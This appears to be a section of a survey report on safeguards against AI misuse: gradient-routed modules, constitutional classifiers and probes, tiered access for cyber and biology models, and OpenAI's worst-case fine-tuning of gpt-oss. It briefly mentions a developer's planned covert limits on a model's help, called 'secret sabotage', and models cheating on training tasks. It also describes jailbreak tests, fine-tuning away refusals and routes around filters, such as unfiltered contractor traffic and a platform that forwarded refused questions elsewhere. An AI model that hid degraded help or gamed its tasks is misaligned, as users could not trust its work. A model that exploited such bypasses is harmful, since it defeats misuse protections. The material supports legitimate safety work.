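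Roland and colleagues' recovery test was small. They retrained each model on 512 passages from each removed subject, about 0.5 million tokens, though they allowed up to 200 passes through them. O'Brien and colleagues used nearly 600 times as much text to attack their filtered models, and the SGTM model needed 92 million tokens of biology to recover. Roland and colleagues accept that a better-equipped attacker would probably recover some of the removed ability. GRAM resists a weak attack about as well as filtering does, but their results don't show whether it would also match filtering against a strong one.

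This test also gave the attacker the same 0.5 million tokens at every model size, which may make the trend with scale look better than it is. That amount was more than a fifth of all the virology text in the smallest model's training data, but only about 0.2% of it for the largest. Larger models recovered less of the lost ability, as one would expect when the attacker's text shrinks a hundredfold relative to the virology text in the training data. An attacker willing to retrain a larger model would probably also collect more text.

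A more basic difficulty is entanglement, the same overlap between dangerous and harmless knowledge that limits unlearning. A core that learns enough biology to be useful may be able to work out some of what the virology module was meant to keep separate, but moving more biology into the module takes it away from ordinary users. Anthropic considers this a deeper problem for both filtering and GRAM, and thinks some capabilities may be impossible for any method to separate cleanly. The experiments avoided the hardest cases by separating whole academic fields, which are easy to label by source. A hospital that needs ordinary virology but not the most dangerous parts would have to take the whole virology module or none of it.

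Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, criticise earlier gradient routing for a different reason. They argue that giving each source of text its own weights becomes impractical with millions of sources and keeps the model from learning what the sources have in common. In their method, each source uses its own random selection from a large pool of neurons, alongside shared neurons that are always on. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles and could remove facts found in only one article while keeping those the article shared with others.

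That suits a publisher who wants one article removed, but it is less suitable for dangerous knowledge, which usually appears in many documents and would survive the removal of any one. A developer could treat a whole subject as a single source, as Ghosal and colleagues did with the Harry Potter books, but this again requires labels for the subject. GRAM also has a shared core that learns from every subject, which addresses part of Ghosal and colleagues' criticism.

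Nobody yet knows whether GRAM's modules would stay separate through the later stages of development. All the experiments described here were done in pretraining, and Roland and colleagues have not tested the effect of turning the model into an assistant. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, have since used gradient routing in later training, with models of up to 32 billion parameters, but to stop models from cheating on tasks rather than to remove knowledge. The GRAM and SGTM experiments also used loss as their measure, so they do not show how well the models would answer a virologist's questions after the knowledge was removed.

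Anthropic has not used GRAM in its production models and is not sure it ever will. The method would complicate the most expensive stage of development, and the company would have to choose the modules before pretraining began. If it discovered a new dangerous subject afterwards, it would have no module to delete for that subject.

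## Filters around a running model: Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic can add a filtering classifier to a finished model at any time, whereas it would have to choose GRAM's modules before pretraining. When the classifier detects a forbidden subject, the software around the model blocks the exchange or passes it to a weaker model. The knowledge stays in the model, so a determined attacker may still try to extract it, as Anthropic acknowledges.

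Filters suit a company that runs its own models. The company does not have to retrain the model, and it avoids the damage that unlearning tends to do to the model's knowledge of neighbouring sciences. It can revise the filter within weeks and switch it off for a trusted vaccine laboratory. Anthropic has published test results for two generations of its filters and disclosed several ways they fell short.

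### Training a classifier from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) introduced the method. The developer first writes a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to block and to allow. For chemical weapons, it lists acquiring restricted chemicals as content to block and explaining high-school chemistry as content to allow. Without the list of allowed content, the classifier would block far more harmless requests.

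A language model with no refusal training then writes requests covering both lists, along with answers to them. To add variety, software translates and rewords these examples and applies known jailbreaking techniques to them. The developer adds harmless requests collected from contractors, then fine-tunes language models on the whole set to make two classifiers.

The input classifier reads the request. The output classifier reads the answer as the model produces it, because users expect to see text appear without waiting for a check at the end. After each token $t$, it estimates the probability $p_t$ that the complete answer will be harmful. Training lowers

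$$L = \lambda L_{\text{text}} - \sum_{t}\big[\,y \ln p_t + (1-y)\ln(1-p_t)\,\big]$$

where $y$ is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, $L_{\text{text}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting text, and $\lambda$ sets how much that loss counts. The sum penalises wrong estimates at every token, so the classifier learns to recognise a harmful answer from its opening words. If $p_t$ rises above a threshold, the software stops the answer.

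To cover a new subject, the developer edits the rules, generates new examples and retrains the classifiers. This takes far less work than filtering the subject out of the training data.

### The 2025 tests

Sharma and colleagues were mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that work on nearly every question in a subject. They reason that a novice trying to make a weapon would need detailed help with many separate steps and could not check whether the answers were right. A jailbreak that works only occasionally would therefore be of limited use.

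Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get it to answer ten forbidden questions about CBRN weapons. In more than 3,000 estimated hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. A software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer, which made one participant appear to have succeeded.

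The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical for ordinary use, so the team trained new classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, with rules about chemical weapons. In automated tests, the model with these classifiers refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts not used in training, while the model without them refused 14%. On real traffic from Anthropic's chatbot, the classifiers raised the share of refused requests by 0.38 percentage points. They also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

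These are good results, but Sharma and colleagues measured resistance to human attackers on one system and the practical costs on another.

### Reading the whole exchange

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that this design had a weakness, because a classifier that sees only the answer can miss harm that would be obvious to someone who had also read the request. They replaced the input classifier with one that reads the request and then follows the answer with the request in view. The new classifier alone gave better protection than the older pair but took about 50% more computing.

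To reduce the computing, they split the work into two stages. A small classifier reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges, about 10% of the traffic, to a larger one that makes the decision. If the small classifier costs $c_1$ per exchange and the large one $c_2$, the average cost is

$$c = c_1 + 0.1\,c_2$$

The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one, so the average is roughly $0.43\,c_2$, less than half the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything. The small classifier can be oversensitive because its false alarms only lead to a check by the large one.

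Cunningham and colleagues then found an even cheaper first stage. As the guarded model writes, it has to calculate its own activations anyway, and a probe can read signs of harmful content from them at almost no extra cost. The probe's score at token $t$ is

$$s_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\big(w\cdot\psi_{t-k} + b\big)$$

where $\psi_t$ are the activations at that token and $w$ and $b$ are numbers learned in training. A higher score means the exchange is more likely to be harmful. Averaging over the last $M$ tokens prevents a single odd word from setting off the alarm.

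The finished system uses a probe for the first stage and combines a probe with a separate classifier for the second. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with the 0.38% reported for the 2025 system. It needed less than a fortieth of the computing used by the single large classifier that read whole exchanges. If that classifier used 50% more computing than the 2025 system, the filter would add about 1% to the computing needed to run a model. This estimate is rough because the papers measured computing use on different models.

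People spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the finished system, and none got it to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Skilled attackers have found jailbreaks for earlier versions, usually after many hours of work, so these filters make jailbreaking slower and rarer but don't rule it out.

### Why most flagged users are innocent

A filter that flags one exchange in 2,000 sounds precise, but harmful requests may be much rarer than that. Let $b$ be the share of requests that are harmful, $r$ the share of those that the filter catches, and $f$ the share of harmless requests that it flags by mistake. Its precision, the share of flagged requests that really are harmful, is

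$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every million requests are harmful and that the filter catches 95 of them. The table shows the results at three false-alarm rates. One is 1%, and the other two are close to the published figures for the 2025 and 2026 filters, assuming that everything those filters flagged was harmless.

| Harmless requests flagged | Innocent requests flagged per million | Harmful requests caught | Precision |
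|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.38% | 3,800 | 95 | 2.4% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 95 | 16% |

Even at the lowest rate, about five of every six flagged requests are harmless. If harmful requests were ten times rarer, 98% of flagged requests would be harmless. A company that banned every flagged user would therefore mostly ban people with harmless requests, such as students, doctors and chemists.

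The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate, which would be very disruptive if the monitor blocked people. After each response, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation it has just had. The assessment includes a priority score for human review, so reviewers can start with the most serious cases and a false alarm need not interrupt the user.

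On Claude Fable 5, the monitor caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they exclude misuse that both missed. Anthropic has used the monitor since June 2026, and Zhang and colleagues report that it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

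### From blocking to rerouting

Anthropic first released models with its biological weapons filters in May 2025, under AI Safety Level 3, its name for a stricter set of safeguards. According to Anthropic, it also used more powerful classifiers, run separately from live conversations, to search for jailbreaks, and outside firms monitored forums and black markets for signs of them. The company exempted some users from the filters after manually checking their organisations and security practices.

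Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, so the filters at that time were mostly meant to stop novices from getting help to recreate known biological weapons.

Anthropic could not be as confident about its 2026 models. It had restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, but in June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with much broader filters. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that questions on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology would go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, users are told when this happens, and Anthropic said it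 happened in less than 5% of sessions.

Rerouting makes each false alarm less disruptive for the user, so the developer can more easily justify a very broad filter. A student with a harmless question about cells gets an answer from a slightly weaker model instead of a refusal. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions rerouted in this way. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic expected many false alarms, but that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic had found in its assessments that the model could give a malicious user significant help.

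Anthropic also planned to limit, without telling users, how well Fable 5 could help them build frontier language models, according to the launch announcement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Researchers and developers called this "secret sabotage", and Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported the company's retreat the day after the launch. A hidden limit could lead users to rely on bad work, whereas they could look for help elsewhere if they knew that a weaker model had answered.

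In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology filter's rules with advice from experts, described harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, this reduced the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Two months after launch, Anthropic was therefore willing to let Fable 5 answer most of the biology questions rerouted at launch, such as requests to interpret laboratory results or explain symptoms.

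The filter still reroutes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, now to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says this makes Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. For a vaccine researcher, the public version is much like a model that never learned virology, except that Anthropic can restore the capability by lifting the filter.

### Eleven months with the filters off

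A filter only works on the traffic that passes through it. Anthropic disclosed in its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, that a large stream of traffic from contractors who give feedback on its models had bypassed the biological filters for almost a year. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that about 50,000 people had roughly 133 million unfiltered exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026. The vast majority of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

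The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It turned off the blocking and the logging, so Anthropic had no record of flagged conversations that might have alerted its staff. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors did not screen people well enough to keep out an attacker. Anthropic thinks someone planning an attack could probably have been hired by one of them before April 2026.

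Anthropic investigated by having Claude Sonnet 5 search for harmful biological content in everything people had typed on these platforms. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams accounted for 757 and deliberate tests of the safeguards for another 378, which leaves 62 from neither source. This is fairly reassuring, although the search was also a classifier and could have missed requests that looked harmless.

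The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees with the company that the main worry is that there may be other gaps like this one. He suspects that someone who claims to have beaten the filters may well have found a way around them without needing a jailbreak. The 128-token error in the 2025 tests was a small example of the same problem. In both cases the software around the classifier failed, which tests of the classifier alone would not reveal.

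Filtering virology out of the training data would have closed this gap, because the contractors' model would have lacked the knowledge regardless of the software settings.

### Research that the filter let through

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biological research that could also support weapons development. The scientists had evaded the company's ban on access from certain regions. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm, and none of the cases involved Fable 5.

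In two of the cases, the filters worked as intended. In one, they blocked every exchange about a grant application for research that would have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more harmful. In the other, a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but the filters on the stronger models confined the work to two of Anthropic's weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. The company estimates that these gave limited help, mainly with data analysis and study design.

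The chikungunya case also shows how a user can avoid a filter that works. The request came through an unauthorised platform serving dozens of life scientists, and its developers had set it up to send a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days. One company's filter offers limited protection if another company's model will answer the same questions.

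In the other three cases, the filters blocked little or nothing. Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The filter allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, although the same findings could help someone make a virus more dangerous. The other two researchers worked on venoms and toxins that could lead to either medicines or weapons. The filter let most of their requests through because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons, and these compounds were new.

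Anthropic concludes that a classifier "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm" when the user's intent is unclear. For example, the narrower filter on Anthropic's Opus 5 let the smallpox-related application through, while the broader one on its Fable 5 reroutes virology questions, which also shuts out legitimate virologists.

The five cases cannot show how often the filters fail, because Anthropic can report only the misuse it found. To find misuse, it also needs conversations to review, and some of these users reached Claude through services that retain no data. In the two toxin cases, Anthropic banned the accounts for breaking its location rules, so it might not have acted against the same work by someone in a permitted country.

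On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Better classifiers could reduce both false alarms and successful jailbreaks, but they would help less with requests like the smallpox-related grant application, where the danger depends on who is asking and how they plan to use the answer.

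## Restricting who may use the model: Claude Mythos Preview and trusted access

With access control, a developer can consider who is asking as well as the text, which is all a classifier can assess. In April 2026, Anthropic relied on access control for a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's announcement of 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes Claude Mythos Preview as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to 11 large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model defensively, to search their own and open-source code for flaws and simulate attacks on their own systems. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage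 credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

The model had already found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers did not know about. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The developers fixed both before Anthropic described them.

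*Project Glasswing: An initial update* reports that the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The model rated 6,202 flaws as high or critical, and reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of them. About 91% of those checked were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had rated them. If the rest are similar, the scan found nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

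In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members from over 15 countries. Many of these members work in power, water, healthcare and communications, and each had to meet security requirements before joining. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the European Union's cybersecurity agency and NATO also received access.

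### How large the jump in ability was

Most of these figures come from Anthropic and its partners, and the number of flaws found depends on how hard people looked. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence. It treated finding a flaw and exploiting one as separate abilities, since an attacker needs both.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index of exploitation ability. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The UK government's AI Security Institute also reported, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, that the model did significantly better than its predecessors on simulated attacks with many steps.

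The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But the partners had just received a lot of free computing to look for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than the AI tools the project had already used.

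Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that OpenAI's specialised model GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos Preview at both tasks in outside tests. Epoch AI thinks some comparisons made the two companies' models look closer than they were, because testers used an early version of Mythos Preview or benchmarks that both models had nearly mastered.

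The clearest improvement was therefore in exploiting flaws, the skill that seems most useful to an attacker. Defenders benefit from it too, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms, which saves its users a lot of checking. A version that could find flaws but not exploit them would be less useful to the defenders Anthropic wanted to help.

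### Why developers did not remove the skill

Anthropic attributes the model's hacking ability to its general strength in programming and reasoning. Finding a flaw requires reading code closely and noticing where it could behave differently from what its author intended, as ordinary debugging does. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) uses programming as its example of the conflict between safety and usefulness, because strong coding ability is very valuable to legitimate users but could also support cyberattacks.

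The flaws that Mythos Preview found are evidence that filtering training data would not be enough. Nobody had written about them, so the model could not have memorised them. A developer could leave out every published account of a break-in and still produce a model that discovers new flaws by reading code. Removing those accounts might make the model slower or clumsier at exploiting flaws, but Anthropic has not published an experiment measuring the effect.

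Biology is different in this respect. O'Brien and colleagues filtered biology data on the theory that dangerous biological work requires particular facts that relatively few documents contain. Software attacks also involve particular facts, such as the names and uses of hacking tools, but a model that programs well could look up or work out many of them.

Anthropic experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" cyber capabilities while training a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, according to a company statement quoted by ITPro. Opus 4.7 was less capable at hacking than Mythos Preview, but that does not show whether the experiment worked, because the two models may have differed in many other ways.

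Roland and colleagues ran the published experiment that came closest to testing a filter. They left cybersecurity out of the training data of small models, but measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they wrote programs. Other researchers have tried to remove cybersecurity knowledge after training. Their results conflict, partly because they measured different things.

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a large drop in scores on the cybersecurity questions in WMDP, the harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, with little effect on ordinary computing questions. *AGT^AO* (2026) found that the results of unlearning depend heavily on the method. After a crude method was applied, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 15% on a computer science test, below the 25% expected from guessing. Asked about a tool for testing software, it answered "Fuzzer box white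 black code". The paper's own method kept the computer science score at 51%, about where it had started.

These are quizzes, however, and a model can answer questions about computing without being able to write a working program. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) tested programming directly and found that existing unlearning methods left models practically unusable for writing code. Its own method largely avoided this damage, but it was designed to remove copyrighted, insecure or outdated code, which is a narrower target than the ability to hack.

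*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a method that puts a special marker in front of hazardous sentences in the training text instead of erasing what the model knows. General encyclopedia text was enough to protect the model's other abilities when the hazardous topic was biology, but for cybersecurity the researchers had to add 4,173 documents from within the field. Harmless security knowledge is closer to the hazardous kind, so without those documents the model would tend to refuse harmless security questions too.

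A developer could probably lower a model's score on a security quiz with only a modest loss of other abilities. No one knows whether it could remove the ability to exploit unfamiliar software without making the model a worse programmer, and companies that earn much of their money from programmers have little reason to take the risk. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, not to be more capable than the public GPT-5.5. The public model already had most of the skill, and OpenAI restricted who could use that skill freely instead of removing it.

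### Matching users to categories of knowledge

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) had proposed a general version of this approach. A system that has only the conversation must infer the user's purpose from it, and users can lie. Proof of identity or a professional certificate is much harder to fake.

In this proposal, experts first sort sensitive material into categories by subject and risk, then decide what a user must prove to see each one. Wybitul gives an example for the biology of pathogens:

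| Risk | Example | Check required |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Basic knowledge | None |
| Moderate | Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing tool | Proof of identity |
| High | Viral surface proteins | Biosafety certificate |

When the model starts to produce text in a restricted category, the system checks whether the user has the right credentials. If not, it can refuse and explain which verification is missing. In doubtful cases it can answer but keep more detailed records. An attacker who splits a harmful request into innocent-looking questions would have more trouble than today, because the system would refuse those questions too unless the attacker had credentials.

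The system needs a reliable way to recognise each category. Wybitul considers three options but does not test them. Training a separate model for each group of users is robust but impractical with dozens of groups. Classifiers already exist, but attackers can sometimes evade them. The third option is to keep each subject in its own part of the network and detect when that part becomes active. Roland and colleagues later built modules of this kind that a company could switch on for trusted users.

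Wybitul argues that the inconvenience would be small. Identity checks cost less than $2 per user, and an estimate based on how people use Claude suggests that even a badly designed system, one that demanded verification for every question about pathogens, would affect only 0.85% of requests. That estimate doesn't apply to cybersecurity, because programming is one of the main uses of these models, and a rule that caught every request to examine code for flaws would affect many more people. Wybitul also accepts that some harmful activities may consist entirely of steps that harmless work also needs, which seems to be true of much of hacking.

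### How OpenAI and Anthropic check their users

Both companies now run programmes with several levels of access. OpenAI's cybersecurity programme is called Daybreak. Anthropic opened an expanded version of its own programme in October 2026 and moved the Glasswing members into the top tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the expanded version. For biology, OpenAI offers a family of specialised models called GPT-Rosalind, and *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* sets out its two tiers.

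| Tier | Who may apply | What approval allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised simulated attacks and exploit development |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
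| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals, organisations and governments | Defensive work with fewer refusals on some models |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and specialised cyber models |
| OpenAI Rosalind Discovery | Organisations | Everyday life-science research |
| OpenAI Rosalind Research | Organisations | Advanced biological research with the newest Rosalind model |

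An individual who applies to Anthropic must show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must provide its registration details and describe its security work. For Red Team Access, it must also give evidence of expertise, such as a professional accreditation or public credit for discovering a flaw, and attest to security measures that include background checks. Anthropic aims to answer applications for the lowest tier within two days and for the middle tier within two weeks. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the top tier.

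OpenAI makes similar checks. Individuals must also have a paid plan and protect their account with a physical security key, which makes it harder for someone else to take over an approved account. After approval, the model's behaviour changes only once an administrator has enabled Daybreak for particular people or projects and users have turned it on for their requests. This limits accidental use, but many approved users will still run into refusals until they find the right setting.

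Neither company removes every restriction. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, attacks meant to knock services offline and the mass destruction of data. OpenAI still blocks activities such as stealing passwords and breaking into other people's systems.

OpenAI's rules for biology place more responsibility on institutions. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) requires legitimate research with a clear public benefit, oversight to prevent misuse, and access limited to approved people in a secure environment. A separate programme, described in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, reduces restrictions on OpenAI's general models. The research must fit the institution's mission, and the institution must name someone responsible for watching for misuse by its staff and must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. Individuals can get cyber access on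 their own but cannot get Rosalind, perhaps because independent researchers find many software flaws, whereas most advanced biology takes place in institutions that already have safety committees.

The companies also want records of what approved users do. Anthropic requires members of its cyber programme to let it retain their data, except for some organisations that were already exempt. OpenAI's approvals do not exempt users from data retention, although customers can arrange that separately. Rosalind Discovery users pass a less demanding review than Rosalind Research users, but are monitored more strictly. These records address a gap in Anthropic's investigations of biological misuse, where some users had reached Claude through services that kept no data. However, they also link real names to sensitive research questions, which Wybitul lists as a risk because the records could leak or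 be used for surveillance.

### Who is left out

Before these models, a security team's strength depended mostly on its people, data and equipment. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that a team's strength now also depends on access to models, which gives two companies a say in which defenders get the best tools. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing to about 200 members, it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such access.

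One reason for Anthropic to start with large organisations was that far more people depend on a widely used browser or operating system than on one company's website, so fixing it protects many people who never get access to the model themselves. But a hospital or small town may also run old or unusual software that no Glasswing member maintains, and it would have to defend that software with weaker tools.

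Access has since widened. Individuals can join the lowest tiers, and Anthropic accepts small testing firms without a major accreditation if they can show, among other things, that they have two certified staff and have been a registered business for a year. In August, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026), Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers. But early users told Axios that people still have to direct these models and check their results, and a small organisation may have nobody with the expertise to do so.

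Access also depends on location. GPT-Rosalind was available only in the United States when it launched in April 2026, and OpenAI opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September. Its special plan for academic laboratories is still limited to American universities, but OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes sponsored access for qualified teams anywhere that are working on defences against epidemics. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions because OpenAI cannot carry out its checks there. Wybitul suggests that companies review applications by hand where the usual certificates do not exist, but this requires more staff and judgement.

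A foreign user also depends on decisions in Washington. On 12 June, the White House ordered a ban on the use of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by pausing both models for everyone. The suspension was temporary, but a foreign bank or power company that relied on the models would have lost them without warning. Some users prefer a weaker model that they can run themselves, partly because an open-weights model cannot be withdrawn in this way.

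### Errors, insiders and theft

Members of a group on the chat platform Discord told Bloomberg that they had gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. Fortune (2026) reports that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group used that person's access and information from an earlier leak at another company to guess the model's online location. They reportedly did not use the model for attacks, but they still had access two weeks later. Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that they had access before the US government's cybersecurity agency did.

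Anthropic said it had no evidence that the intrusion affected its systems. But although the company had chosen its partners carefully, it lost control of the model through a contractor. Contractors had similarly bypassed its biological filters for eleven months. Vetting customers does little good if there are easier ways to get access to the model.

The vetting can also go wrong. OpenAI found a technical error in its verification process for Daybreak Blue and removed access from the affected individual accounts, whose owners had to reapply. It does not say how many accounts were affected or whether anyone unsuitable had been approved. Wrongly refusing a defender is a less visible mistake, since the defender just has to use a weaker model.

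Someone who passes every check can still misuse the model or have their account stolen. The limits on user numbers, the security keys and the retained data make misuse riskier for the person doing it, but an authorised simulated attack still looks almost the same as a real one. The simulated attack is legitimate because the system's owner has permitted it, and the model cannot detect that permission. Anthropic asks companies with their own attack-testing teams to confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, which relies on the applicant's promise rather than a check on each use. OpenAI says that widening access further will depend on greater confidence about which systems users are targeting and whether they have permission.

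Access control also leaves the whole capability in the model's weights. The Discord group gained access to a running copy, which Anthropic could shut off. Someone who stole the weights could run the model indefinitely, without identity checks, records or filters. A model trained on filtered data would still lack the dangerous knowledge after a theft, until someone retrained it.

### A head start of a few months

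Even a perfect system of checks controls access only to the company's own model. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. Open-weights models trail the best closed ones by only months, so people whom no company has vetted will eventually have the same capability. Restricting Mythos Preview could only delay attackers' access to that capability while defenders repaired their software.

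Anthropic kept such models from the public for only two months. In May it said that no company, itself included, had strong enough safeguards to release them safely. On 9 June it released Fable 5, relying on the rerouting filters described earlier. It kept the less restricted Mythos models for approved users.

How much the delay helps depends on how quickly people can fix the flaws the models find, and open-source projects were slow to fix them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects responsible, and 75 of them had been fixed. Another 827 confirmed flaws were waiting to be reported. The count probably missed some fixes, and many projects had only just received their reports. Companies repairing their own code were much faster, using the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. But many open-source projects depend on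 volunteers, who took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

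## Releasing the weights: OpenAI's gpt-oss and the open models since

The filters and identity checks described so far do not come with a model's published weights, so anyone who runs the model elsewhere can leave them out. Anzen Research audited Kimi K3, a large open-weights model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as served by Moonshot with a filter and by another company without one. Some behaviours differed several-fold between the two. The filter may not explain the whole difference, because only Moonshot's version reasoned before answering.

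A little fine-tuning removes an open model's refusals, and people regularly publish "uncensored" copies. The remaining protection is to release a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge, through filtered training data, a module deleted before release or unlearning that lasts. Even that protects only until someone retrains the model on suitable data, which cost less than $80 for the filtered protein models.

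A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights therefore needs to know what the model could do after a capable attacker has modified it. In 2025, OpenAI tried to find out by attacking its own model, gpt-oss.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 in two sizes, with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, using the CBRN filter from its closed model GPT-4o. It then trained the models to refuse unsafe requests.

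Developers of open models had usually estimated danger by how often a model refused. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that this measures only the released version, which an attacker can change. They trained the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, suitable data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the ability to build a comparable model from scratch. For comparison, the original training run took 2.1 million processor-hours, or about $8.4 million at the $4 an hour assumed in the protein study. Most tests of tamper resistance assume an attacker with a much smaller budget.

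The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests brought its refusals close to zero and left its other abilities intact. The team then trained it further on biology, with a web browser available, and on practice hacking challenges. OpenAI kept the resulting models private.

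OpenAI judged the results against its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level in biology or cybersecurity, even after the fine-tuning.

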